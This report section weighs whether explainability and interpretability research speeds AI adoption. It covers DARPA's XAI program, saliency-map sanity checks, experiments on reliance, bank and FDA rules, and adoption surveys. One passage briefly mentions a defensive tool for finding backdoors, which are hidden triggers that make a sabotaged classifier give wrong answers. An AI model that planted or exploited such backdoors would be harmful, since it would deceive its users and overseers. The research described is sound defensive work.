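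Gunning and Aha recognized that no automatic score could show whether an explanation worked, so the program needed experiments with people. Researchers were to measure whether users liked the explanations, could predict what the system would do, performed their tasks better and trusted the system appropriately. The Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator. The experiments were to compare full explanations with partial ones, with none, and with an ordinary system that could not produce explanations. AI Forge's published measures of success do not include similar measures of users' decisions.

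### What the program found and who used it

Matt Turek, the program's manager, summarized the results in slides from July 2021. About 12,700 people had taken part in the user studies, most of them unsupervised. They preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for the help to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could worsen it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) similarly warns that users may misunderstand explanations or find them overwhelming.

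Turek also reported that explanations help more when the AI is wrong, which is when users need them. But the slide gives no effect sizes, and it cites a report on the program's first phase, when each team tested its own system on problems the team had chosen.

One experiment shows that understanding an algorithm can differ from making better decisions with it. Researchers from Rutgers University and GE Healthcare showed radiologists example X-rays chosen to teach them how an algorithm recognized a collapsed lung. The radiologists could then predict the algorithm's answer better than they could identify the condition. Predicting its answers might help them catch its mistakes, but only if they could also tell when an answer was wrong.

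Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), who worked on the Charles River team, concluded that explanations have to be highly tailored to the situation. That conclusion fits poorly with the program's plan to end with a general toolkit. According to the program's web page, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, defense or commercial developers could then build it into their own systems.

There seems to be no public record of a military unit using an XAI product in operations. Turek's slides describe the work with GE Healthcare and a collaboration with an intelligence research agency, but no fielded military system. The Pentagon's operational testing office published DOT&E's *XAI* (2022) in May 2022, a year after the program's scheduled end. It restates the program's aims and names no product. Some of the ideas or code may have entered military systems without credit, and defense technology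 often takes longer than a year to reach users. Still, someone who expected explanations to speed up adoption would have hoped for at least one public example by now.

By early 2018, DARPA was also planning Assured Autonomy, an outgrowth of XAI with a 2019 budget nearly as large as XAI's. Its researchers used mathematical proofs, simulation and monitoring to guarantee that a system would stay within safe limits. DARPA expected this to let the Pentagon deploy autonomous systems "more rapidly and efficiently," the same benefit it had promised from explanations.

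Civilian agencies took up explainable AI too, and in 2021 NIST published four principles for it: a system should give reasons for its outputs, its users should understand those reasons, the reasons should correctly reflect how it reached the output, and it should operate only within the conditions it was designed for. NIST was right to separate clear reasons from correct ones, because some of the period's most popular tools produced convincing explanations that had little to do with the model.

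### Saliency maps and the checks that some failed

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that mattered most to a model's decision. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the model's score for a label would change if each pixel changed slightly:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Here x is the list of pixel values, S is the score for the label and E is the map. Suppose a toy model takes two pixels and computes S = 3x₁ + 0.5x₂. The gradient is (3, 0.5), so the map shows the first pixel as six times as important as the second. Replacing the 3 and the 0.5 with random numbers would change the map.

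In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They took trained image networks and replaced the learned weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back until no learned weights remained. A map that explains what a network has learned should look very different by then. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorize, and compared the maps with those from networks trained on the true labels. In their example of CT scans, an explanation that stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses cannot have explained how the scans relate to the real ones.

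Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which works from the network's last image-processing layer. Guided Backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and the same was true of Guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a model or training data. People expect a network that recognizes birds to use the part of the image showing the bird, so an outline of the bird seems like a good explanation.

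Two other popular methods, integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, gave mixed results. Randomizing the top layers scrambled the positive and negative values in their maps almost immediately, but the shape of the bird remained visible as the researchers randomized several more layers. An engineer who judged these maps by eye could have mistaken a partly randomized network for a working one.

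The test has weaknesses. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends on the task. The researchers made images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, and on these Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. A photograph of a single bird contains little else to highlight, so some failures may be due partly to the test images. Passing also doesn't prove that a map is right, because nobody knows what the correct map looks like. The test is still useful for ruling methods out, and researchers continue to apply it to new ones, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

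### Experiments on people's decisions

Even an explanation that correctly describes the model may not help the person who reads it. *Explanation User Interfaces* (2025), a literature review, reports that researchers still have no common definition of a good explanation and that most have relied on their own intuition. User studies have also measured different things. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) sorted 97 papers by whether they measured trust, understanding, usability or how well the person and the AI performed together. The public benefits only if that joint performance improves, even though trust alone can be enough for a vendor to sell a system.

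Early experiments made explanations look useful, but *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the AI in these experiments usually did better alone than with a person. In one experiment, people identified fake hotel reviews correctly 51 percent of the time by themselves and 75 percent with AI help, while the AI alone was right 87 percent of the time. Anything that made people defer to the AI would have raised their scores, whether or not they understood the AI.

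Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the LSAT questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, with about 100 people in each group. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted words that LIME had identified as influential. For the LSAT, one of the researchers wrote the explanations using a prep book. Participants earned more for accuracy, and on the reviews they could not get the largest bonuses by copying the AI.

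On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time. Those who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89 percent of the time, which was better than either the person or the AI alone. Those who also saw an explanation were right 88 percent of the time, which was not significantly different. The researchers found no significant gain from explanations on the other two tasks either, and replacing LIME's highlights with a person's did not significantly improve the results. For beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects largely canceled out.

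Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, explaining its answer improved people's accuracy by 5 percent over showing its confidence alone. Most of these mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, so participants may have learned to distrust the AI. This could help reconcile the experiment with Turek's slides, since explanations may help with wrong answers when users could have spotted the error themselves. An analyst who needs AI because the task is too hard to do alone may not be able to spot the error.

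Participants valued some explanations more than their results justified. A person wrote the most elaborate explanations, which argued for two answers whenever the AI was unsure. On the beer reviews, 70 percent of participants who saw these explanations said the AI's help was useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only its confidence. On the LSAT, the figures were 63 and 45 percent.

These were online workers doing short tasks, but the evidence on professionals is not much better. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023), a post by XAI researchers, describes a study with fraud analysts at Feedzai, a financial technology company. The analysts judged real past transactions, and the researchers knew which ones had been fraudulent. According to the post, none of the popular explanation methods improved the analysts' performance over seeing the model's prediction alone.

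In a randomized experiment published in JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians in the United States to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time. A standard AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when a heat map over the X-ray explained its output. The researchers also tested models with deliberate biases, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia too readily in older patients. Those models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them, and the difference between the two was small enough to be due to chance. The heat maps could have alerted clinicians that a model was relying on the wrong features, but few seem to have benefited.

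Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations made no significant difference. Results varied widely, and some experiments did find that explanations improve decisions, but a government can't assume that adding them to a system will have that effect.

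### Acceptance and appropriate reliance

The results with beer reviews and the LSAT suggest how a system could become more popular while the decisions people make with it get worse. Suppose an AI system gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. Overriding the AI always produces the opposite answer, so users are right whenever they accept good advice or reject bad advice. Explanations make them more willing to accept both:

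| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right advice accepted, out of 80 | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong advice accepted, out of 20 | 8 | 14 |
| All advice accepted | 80 | 90 |
| Correct decisions | 84 | 82 |

If explanations lead users to accept *a* more pieces of right advice and *b* more pieces of wrong advice, acceptance rises by *a* + *b* and the number of correct decisions changes by *a* − *b*. In the table, acceptance rises by 10 and the number of correct decisions falls by 2. An agency that tracked only how often its staff followed the AI's advice would count this result as a success.

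With the acceptance rates in the table, explanations improve overall accuracy once the AI is right more than about 86 percent of the time, because there is less wrong advice to accept. This matters for applying the older experiments today, since current models answer LSAT questions far better than the one Bansal and colleagues used. But explanations still lead users to accept more of the errors that remain. If the AI is right in 95 of 100 cases, users accept on average 3.5 of the 5 wrong answers with explanations and 2 without. They also accept 4.75 more right answers, so explanations are worthwhile unless accepting a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That is almost certainly the case in choosing military targets, but may not be in sorting invoices.

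### Explanations that language models write

XAI researchers usually had to build a separate tool to explain a model's output. A chatbot can produce an explanation without one, often without being asked, and the user can ask follow-up questions. But the explanation is more text from the same model, and it may not describe the computation that produced the answer.

In a 2025 experiment with 308 participants, Kim and colleagues found that explanations from a language model made people rely more on its answers, whether right or wrong. Steyvers and colleagues reported the same year that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. The basic problem from the beer reviews therefore persists with language models, and fluent prose may make it worse.

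Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. In both cases, users could check something other than how plausible the answer sounded. Users learn nothing about the model's internals from a link to a source, so the cheapest improvement for them may not require interpretability research.

### Whether examining internals is different

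Supporters of interpretability research can reply that these experiments don't test the work they want funded. XAI mostly explained a system's outputs to its users, and the participants who judged beer and book reviews spent about 17 seconds on each. Engineers can study a model for weeks before its release, alter its activations to check an explanation, and fix the problems they find. Users then benefit from a better model even if they never see an explanation.

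Some of the XAI program's results support this reply. Researchers at Berkeley used an explanation technique to check whether an image classifier was relying on the same kind of evidence as in its training, and to correct its answers when it was not. The classifier's accuracy rose from 82.3 to 85.0 percent on bird species and from 87.5 to 88.9 percent on types of aircraft. These gains were modest, but they didn't require anyone to interpret an explanation. At Carnegie Mellon, researchers built a tool to help people find backdoors, which are hidden triggers that cause a sabotaged classifier to give wrong answers. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than the automated detectors alone.

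But engineers can be misled too. Adebayo and colleagues judged Guided Backpropagation, which computes its maps from a network's internals, inadequate for several main uses, including debugging. Bansal and colleagues cite research in which explanations led data scientists to trust models too much when deciding whether to deploy them. The probes that scored negated sentences backwards could have misled an expert in the same way. Engineers have better means of catching such errors, but only if someone funds the work. Whether newer methods are reliable enough for this work is a separate question.

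The adoption argument also depends on people who are not engineers. A commander or a hospital executive deciding whether to use a system will probably read a summary of what the engineers found, which is itself an explanation. If the summary describes the model's workings in impressive detail but is vague about how the model still fails, it could lead them to approve a system they should reject. The distinction between users and engineers therefore helps justify research that finds and repairs defects, but it does much less to support the claim that understanding a model leads organizations to make better decisions about adopting it. It also does little to justify AI Forge's challenge on automated explanations, which are partly for users.

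AI Forge could test both claims. Researchers could plant known defects in some models, give one group of engineers an interpretability tool and another group only behavioral tests, and count the defects each group finds and the sound models it wrongly flags. They could then give officials the resulting evidence and see whether those who receive the interpretability findings approve more sound systems and fewer defective ones.

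## What banking and medical device regulators require to be explained

Banks and medical device makers have had to justify their models to regulators for years, so the adoption argument should be easiest to confirm in these two sectors. If the rules require an understanding of models that nobody has, research that provides it should increase AI adoption. But a regulator may want reasons for a particular output, evidence that the model performs well, or knowledge of how the model computes its answers, and only the last clearly calls for interpretability research.

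### How banks validate their models

Banks use models to approve loans, detect fraud and estimate their losses in a recession. Model risk management is the practice by which they validate, document and monitor these models. For 15 years, US banks worked from guidance known as SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks. OCC (2011) divided validation into three parts:

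1. To judge conceptual soundness, reviewers examine the model's theory, data, variables and calculations. They also change the inputs slightly to see whether the output moves by a reasonable amount, and try extreme values to find where the model breaks down.
2. In ongoing monitoring, the bank checks that the model still works as markets and customers change. It compares the model with alternatives and investigates overrides, the cases in which staff reject the model's output.
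3. In outcomes analysis, the bank compares the model's predictions with what happened, including in periods that the developers did not use to build it.

If a model predicts that 3 percent of a group of borrowers will default within a year and 5 percent do, outcomes analysis reveals the error only after the bank has made the loans. Reviewers checking the model's conceptual soundness might catch it earlier, for example by noticing that all the training data came from years of rising house prices.

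Conceptual soundness is the closest bank supervisors come to asking about a model's internals. The idea suits models that people design, because an economist who chose eight variables can defend each of them. But the developer of a neural network can document its data, structure and training without knowing what any of its weights represent. Under the 2011 text, a strict reviewer could reject such a model as not understood, while a lenient one could accept it based on the documents and sensitivity tests.

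The OCC also told banks that until they resolved a model's significant deficiencies, they could use it only under very tight constraints. If the deficiencies were too severe to fix, banks were to reject the model. It said validators needed the authority to challenge developers and enough influence to get problems fixed. AI Forge's published terms have no equivalent provisions.

### The 2026 guidance and generative AI

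On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the three parts of validation but says that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism." Supervisors can still act if a bank breaks the law or manages its models so badly that its practices are unsafe. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also softened their wording on bad findings, saying that a bank whose model performs much worse than expected would generally consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping it.

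The agencies mention interpretability once, writing that evaluating a model's theoretical construction may be important for some models, while "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. This gives interpretability tools a recognized place in bank validation, which should help the companies that sell them, although a bank can use benchmarking instead if it finds that cheaper.

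The agencies exclude generative AI and AI agents from the guidance because these are "novel and rapidly evolving." A bank that wants to use a large language model should use its own risk management to choose suitable controls. A commentary in American Banker complained that this leaves bankers to answer many of the hardest questions themselves. The agencies planned to ask the public soon about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin that accompanied the change.

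The exclusion could speed adoption, because banks no longer have to fit a chatbot into a framework written for statistical models. It could also slow adoption, because a cautious bank has no official standard that it can show it has met. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their service providers had relied heavily on the old framework. The guidance contains no explanation requirement for language models, so better interpretability cannot help a bank meet such a requirement. It could help a bank's own risk committee reach a decision, depending on what the committee wants to know.

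In October 2025, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025) asked the White House to encourage broader AI adoption by banks through clearer guidance on managing model risk and outside vendors, better AI knowledge among regulators' staff, and permission to share supervisory information with vendors. It did not ask for research into how models work. This omission suggests that opacity is not the main obstacle to adoption, but the evidence is weak because a trade association has an interest in blaming regulators.

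### Reasons for refusing credit

Lenders have a much firmer duty to explain when they turn someone down. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit generally has 30 days to notify the applicant, and must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. The official commentary says that the reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help.

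According to the commentary, a lender must name the real factor that counted against an applicant, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. The lender need not describe how or why the factor counted against the applicant. It therefore has to know which factors lowered the score, but not why those factors predict default.

Lenders call these standardized reasons "reason codes." Suppose a lender adds up points for four factors and approves anyone with at least 200, and an applicant gets 145. The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed or the average for all applicants.

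| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debt relative to income | 30 | 55 | 25 | 58 | 28 |
| Late payments | 50 | 60 | 10 | 85 | 35 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 40 | 20 | 52 | 32 |
| Recent credit applications | 45 | 48 | 3 | 50 | 5 |
| Total | 145 | 203 | 58 | 245 | 100 |

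If the lender gives two reasons, it would cite debt and length of credit history when comparing the applicant with people who narrowly passed, but late payments and length of credit history when comparing the applicant with all applicants. Both notices would be acceptable, even though they describe the same refusal by the same model. Which notice is right depends on the comparison the lender chooses. More research on the model would not settle this, because everyone can already see exactly how it works.

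Points add up neatly because each factor counts separately. In a machine-learning model, the effect of one factor can depend on another. Suppose a typical approved applicant, with low debt and a long credit history, scores 210. High debt alone would lower the score to 200, and a short history alone would lower it to 205, but the two together lower it to 150. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the 60-point loss by averaging each factor's effect over the two orders in which the factors could change:

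High debt: (10 + 55) / 2 = 32.5

Short history: (5 + 50) / 2 = 27.5

The lender would list debt first. It can work this out by running the model on four versions of the application, without examining the model's internals. With 20 factors there are about a million versions, so software estimates the values from a sample or uses shortcuts that suit certain kinds of model. The results again depend on the applicant chosen for comparison, and some versions may describe people who could not exist. In this example, fixing either problem alone would raise the applicant to the pass mark. That might be the most useful thing to tell the applicant, but Regulation B does not require the lender to say so.

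The method is harder to apply to a language model that reads an applicant's bank statements and letters. The model has no fixed list of factors to switch on and off, and deleting one sentence can change the meaning of the rest. The lender could ask the model for its reasons, but the answer might not describe what drove the decision. Interpretability research could help by establishing which facts the model used. This use of AI offers the strongest support for Amodei's claim that opacity legally blocks AI in mortgage lending. But the lender could avoid the problem by having the language model extract the applicant's income and debts, which staff can check, and leaving the decision to an ordinary scoring model.

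### What the consumer bureau withdrew

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) once held, in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), that the duty to give specific reasons applied in full even when a lender's algorithm was too complicated for the lender to identify them. In a footnote, the bureau warned that methods for explaining a model afterward only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to check how accurate the approximation is.

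In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders that use AI may not pick reasons from the bureau's sample forms when none of them is accurate. For example, if an algorithm rejects an applicant because of their profession, a notice that gives insufficient income as the reason is probably unlawful.

The bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents listed in the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, so a lender that gives false reasons can still break the law, and applicants can still sue. But few applicants can tell when a plausible reason is false. Without a regulator insisting on accurate reasons, lenders have less incentive to pay for explanations that are faithful to the model when a cheaper approximation produces an equally plausible notice.

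European law gives people broader rights to an explanation. The EU's data protection law entitles them to meaningful information about the logic behind certain fully automated decisions, and the EU's AI Act also entitles them to an explanation of the AI system's role in some high-risk decisions.

### Rudin's case for models that need no separate explanation

In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable by design, such as short lists of rules or scorecards, rather than rely on approximate explanations of black boxes. An explanation that matched a black box in every case could replace it. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, it misdescribes the other 10 percent, and the user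 cannot tell which cases those are.

Rudin's argument also depends on the claim that simple models are usually about as accurate as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful variables. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS may draw on more than 130 pieces of information, but Rudin and her colleagues found that three rules based on age, sex and prior offenses did about as well. In a 2018 contest to explain black-box lending models, a team that included Rudin instead submitted an interpretable model that was about as accurate. Rudin thinks companies prefer opaque models partly because they can charge for a secret formula more easily than for three rules. She proposed that nobody should deploy a black box for a high-stakes decision when an interpretable model performs equally well.

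There are good objections to relying on simple models. A readable model can still be unfair, and a lender that used the rule about sex in the COMPAS replacement would be breaking the law. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported in 2021 that participants who could see the workings of a simple model of apartment prices were worse at noticing its large mistakes, possibly because they had too much information. Rudin's claim about accuracy is also harder to apply to language. She has helped build image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with known examples, but nobody has built a rule list that can read a contract as well as a frontier model can.

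For ordinary credit scoring, Rudin's argument is hard to rebut, and it counts against using lending to justify interpretability research. A lender with a table of incomes, debts and payment records can comply with the law today by choosing a model that people can read. It would need interpretability research only if a neural network's extra accuracy were worth the trouble.

### When a clinician can review the basis

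The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. To qualify, the software has to meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns such as the trace from a heart monitor.
2. It works with medical information such as a patient's records, test results and clinical guidelines.
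3. It supports a professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is meant to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely mainly on them.

The fourth condition is the closest this part of the law comes to requiring an explanation. Meeting it is commercially very valuable, because exempt software can be sold without the FDA's permission. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the agency's current interpretation, though developers may satisfy the law in other ways. It recommends that developers identify the software's inputs, summarize its method in plain language, describe the data behind it and report how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also flag missing or unexpected patient information. In one of the FDA's examples, software that ranks cancer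 drugs identifies the clinical studies behind its ranking and shows which studies best match the patient.

A professional can review all of this without knowing what happens inside a neural network. The FDA lists "AI/ML techniques" among the general methods a developer might name. Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* explains that under the earlier 2022 guidance, the FDA expected a detailed description of the algorithm's logic, which could be difficult to give for a machine-learning model. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) predicts that the January 2026 changes will let more products reach the market without FDA review.

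Interpretability research might still help some developers qualify. The FDA notes that clinicians benefit from understanding how the software applied its logic to a particular patient, and for a neural network, that would require a faithful account of the computation. The account would also have to use information that clinicians understand. An explanation that the model gave most weight to the patient's falling kidney function might meet that requirement, but one that refers to a direction in the model's activations would not.

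Software that fails one of the other conditions, for example because it analyzes a scan, is a device however clear its explanations are. The FDA also considers urgency. It does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from blood pressure, smoking and similar information, but it does intend to enforce them if the same software predicts an event within 24 hours. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which gets worse when they have no time to think.

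The exemption assumes that professionals will review the basis of a recommendation if the developer lets them. This assumption is risky because clinicians shown heat maps from biased models mostly failed to benefit from them. A product can avoid FDA review because a doctor could check it, even if busy doctors seldom do.

### What the FDA accepts as evidence

The FDA has authorized many AI-enabled medical devices despite their opacity. Its list of them had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) reports that about three-quarters are in radiology. The true number of authorized devices is probably higher, because the FDA says in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* that it finds entries mainly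 by searching public summaries for AI-related terms.

Clairity's Allix5 shows how little understanding the FDA can accept when it authorizes a device. Allix5 estimates a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from a routine mammogram. The FDA authorized it in May 2025 through its route for new kinds of device. A radiologist can check whether a tool has correctly marked a visible lump, but cannot confirm a five-year risk by looking at an apparently healthy breast, so the FDA judged Allix5 by whether its predictions held up.

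Most devices take an easier route, 510(k) clearance, in which the developer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* reports that 1,195 of the 1,247 devices listed in July 2025, or 96 percent, were cleared this way. Developers of AI tools that read scans typically run them on stored images and compare their answers with those of experts. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that developers also describe the model and its training data, report results for relevant groups of patients and plan to monitor performance after sale. This information would help reviewers see where a device is likely to fail, but developers could provide it without explaining what the network has learned.

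Performance evidence is often limited. IntuitionLabs cites a review of 691 devices, which found that randomized trial data were reported for only 1.6 percent of them and patient outcomes for fewer than 1 percent. These figures may understate the evidence the FDA sees, since the public summaries omit most of what a developer may submit, but a hospital deciding what to buy has to rely on the public record.

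Generative AI is the exception to this record of easy entry. According to The Medical Futurist, none of the devices authorized by September 2026 uses it. That is hard to confirm, because the FDA is still looking for a way to label devices that contain language models. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to regulate such devices, and *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, counted more than 500 comments. The paper sorts devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. Neither measure concerns how well anyone understands the model. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports this sorting but asks for refinements (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). Guidance on AI is among the FDA's priorities for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on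 AI, surgical robots next year*), so developers may have to wait some time for firm rules.

### London's case for accuracy over explanation

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, defended this preference for performance in a 2019 article in the *Hastings Center Report*. He argued that doctors often know that a treatment works long before they know why. Besides aspirin, he cited lithium, which psychiatrists have prescribed for decades to stabilize patients' moods without agreeing on how it works. He added that medical theories about how treatments work are often incomplete or wrong, so a good explanation is a poor substitute for evidence of results. He wants regulators and hospitals to require proof that an AI system is accurate at a specific task and to restrict its use to that task.

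A drug trial from the late 1980s illustrates his point. Patients with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress the irregular beats. The explanation was sensible and the drugs did suppress the beats, but patients who took them died more often than those who took a placebo.

Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman replied in 2022 that the comparison with drugs leaves out responsibility, because software, unlike a drug, makes decisions that a doctor would otherwise make, and malpractice law is not well prepared for this. They also argued that interpretable models make it easier to find and reduce bias. Bjerring and Busch (2021) objected that patients cannot make informed choices if their doctor does not know why the system recommended a treatment. London could answer that a doctor who prescribes lithium can still tell the patient how often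 it works and what its side effects are. That answer is fair for a treatment given to everyone with a diagnosis, but it is less satisfactory when software recommends surgery for only one of two patients with the same diagnosis, because the other patient will want to know what the difference was.

Another weakness of the comparison with drugs is that an AI system's accuracy can change with a hospital's scanners, patients and staff habits, whereas a pill contains the same chemical everywhere. Researchers have found chest X-ray models that relied on signs of which hospital took the image. A validation study at one hospital may therefore be a poor guide to a model's accuracy at another. Interpretability could reveal such a problem before the software reaches a new hospital, although testing the software there would also reveal it.

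Anyone who accepts London's argument should also want many more trials of AI devices, though its supporters sometimes miss this. Doctors can trust a drug without a known mechanism because trials have shown what it does to patients, but few AI devices have comparable public evidence. Interpretability research would then compete with clinical trials for money, and for most devices already on the market, trials look like the better use of it.

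### Whether interpretability would remove an obstacle

| Duty | What it mainly asks for | What can satisfy it without examining a model's internals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice of a credit refusal | Reasons | The factors that lowered the applicant's score most |
| Conceptual soundness of a bank's model | Knowledge of the design | Documentation, sensitivity tests, comparison with other models |
| Monitoring and outcomes analysis | Performance | Predictions compared with results |
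| Exemption for medical decision support | Reasons | Inputs, data, general method and study results |
| Authorization of a medical device | Performance | Test results, usually alongside proof of equivalence |

Banking and medical device regulators have different requirements partly because lenders and hospitals can observe different outcomes. A lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so it has no performance data on the people who might have a complaint. Giving them a specific reason for the refusal lets them correct a mistake in their file or recognize possible discrimination. A hospital can follow up both the patients its software flagged and those it cleared, so it can find false positives and missed cases. Performance evidence can therefore be more useful in medicine, provided someone collects it.

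None of these duties strictly requires knowledge of a model's internals. Interpretability would remove a binding obstacle if improving it, with nothing else changed, would bring a product to market. Lenders and hospitals can already use conventional credit models and the 1,614 authorized devices, so the test hardly applies to those products. The most convincing candidate is a language model that decides on loans from free text, though lenders can redesign the process around it. Another is decision support built on a language model, because a trustworthy account of how the model reached its recommendation could help the developer qualify for the exemption.

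The value of interpretability research is harder to judge for generative AI devices that need authorization. The FDA knows how to test software that marks a lump as present or absent, but a system that can give unlimited different answers is much harder to test. Evidence about the model's internals might show whether good results on a sample of questions will carry over to the rest. If the FDA accepted such evidence in place of some clinical testing, interpretability research would speed adoption directly. The FDA does not appear to have offered developers this option, and current methods would have to be reliable enough to justify it.

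Recent deregulation has reduced the demand for explanations. Since May 2025, the CFPB has withdrawn its warnings about stated reasons for refusing credit that differ from the real ones, bank supervisors have stopped criticizing banks for departing from their guidance on models, and the FDA has begun accepting a more general description of how decision-support software works. These changes may well speed adoption by themselves, but they also give lenders and software companies fewer regulatory reasons to pay for the interpretability tools that the Action Plan calls for researchers to develop.

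## What slows or speeds AI adoption in defense and critical infrastructure

Leaders may refuse to use AI they cannot explain, even where no rule requires their organization to understand it. CNAS claims this happens in the public sector. Surveys, audits and the Pentagon's own record provide some ways to check this claim.

### The reasons organizations give

The best survey evidence that opacity limits AI adoption comes from British finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) surveyed 118 firms on how far various factors constrained their use of AI. Among constraints unrelated to regulation, the Bank ranked "appropriate transparency and explainability" third, after safety, security and robustness in first place and a shortage of talent in second. Sixteen percent of firms called explainability a large constraint and 38 percent a medium one. The order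 depends on how the ratings are counted. If only large and medium ratings count, talent comes first with 57 percent, explainability second with 54 and safety third with 51.

Yet 75 percent of the firms already used AI. Among those using it or planning to, 46 percent said they only partly understood the technology, mostly because they had bought models from other companies. Better documentation from those suppliers would solve part of that problem without new research.

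Opacity may do more to limit what firms use AI for than whether they use it. The firms rated 62 percent of their uses as low in importance, and only 2 percent involved fully autonomous decisions. They rated 12 percent of their uses of foundation models (large general-purpose models, including LLMs) as high in importance, compared with about 17 percent for other AI. This gap is consistent with the adoption argument, but also with the models being new, since firms tend to start with minor tasks.

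Outside finance, surveys of AI adoption seldom cover explainability. Interviewers for *AI Adoption Research*, commissioned by Britain's technology department (DSIT), telephoned 3,500 businesses and asked those not using AI, "Which factors, if any, prevent you from adopting AI in your organisation?" The published answers include skills, cost, unclear regulation and ethical concerns, but not a lack of explainability. In 100 longer interviews, most businesses said their doubts about trusting AI had not prevented or delayed its use.

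| Survey | Respondents | Option closest to opacity | Its rank | Most cited barrier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank of England, 2024 | 118 UK financial firms | Transparency and explainability | Third among non-regulatory constraints | Safety, security and robustness (by the Bank's ranking) |
| DSIT, February to May 2025 | 3,500 UK businesses | None | – | No identified use for AI (71%) |
| Eurostat, 2025 | EU firms that had considered AI | None reported | – | Lack of expertise (70%) |
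| Euro area survey, December 2025 | 4,614 firms with little or no AI use | Distrust of AI-based results | Fifth of six (13%) | Lack of AI skills (25%) |

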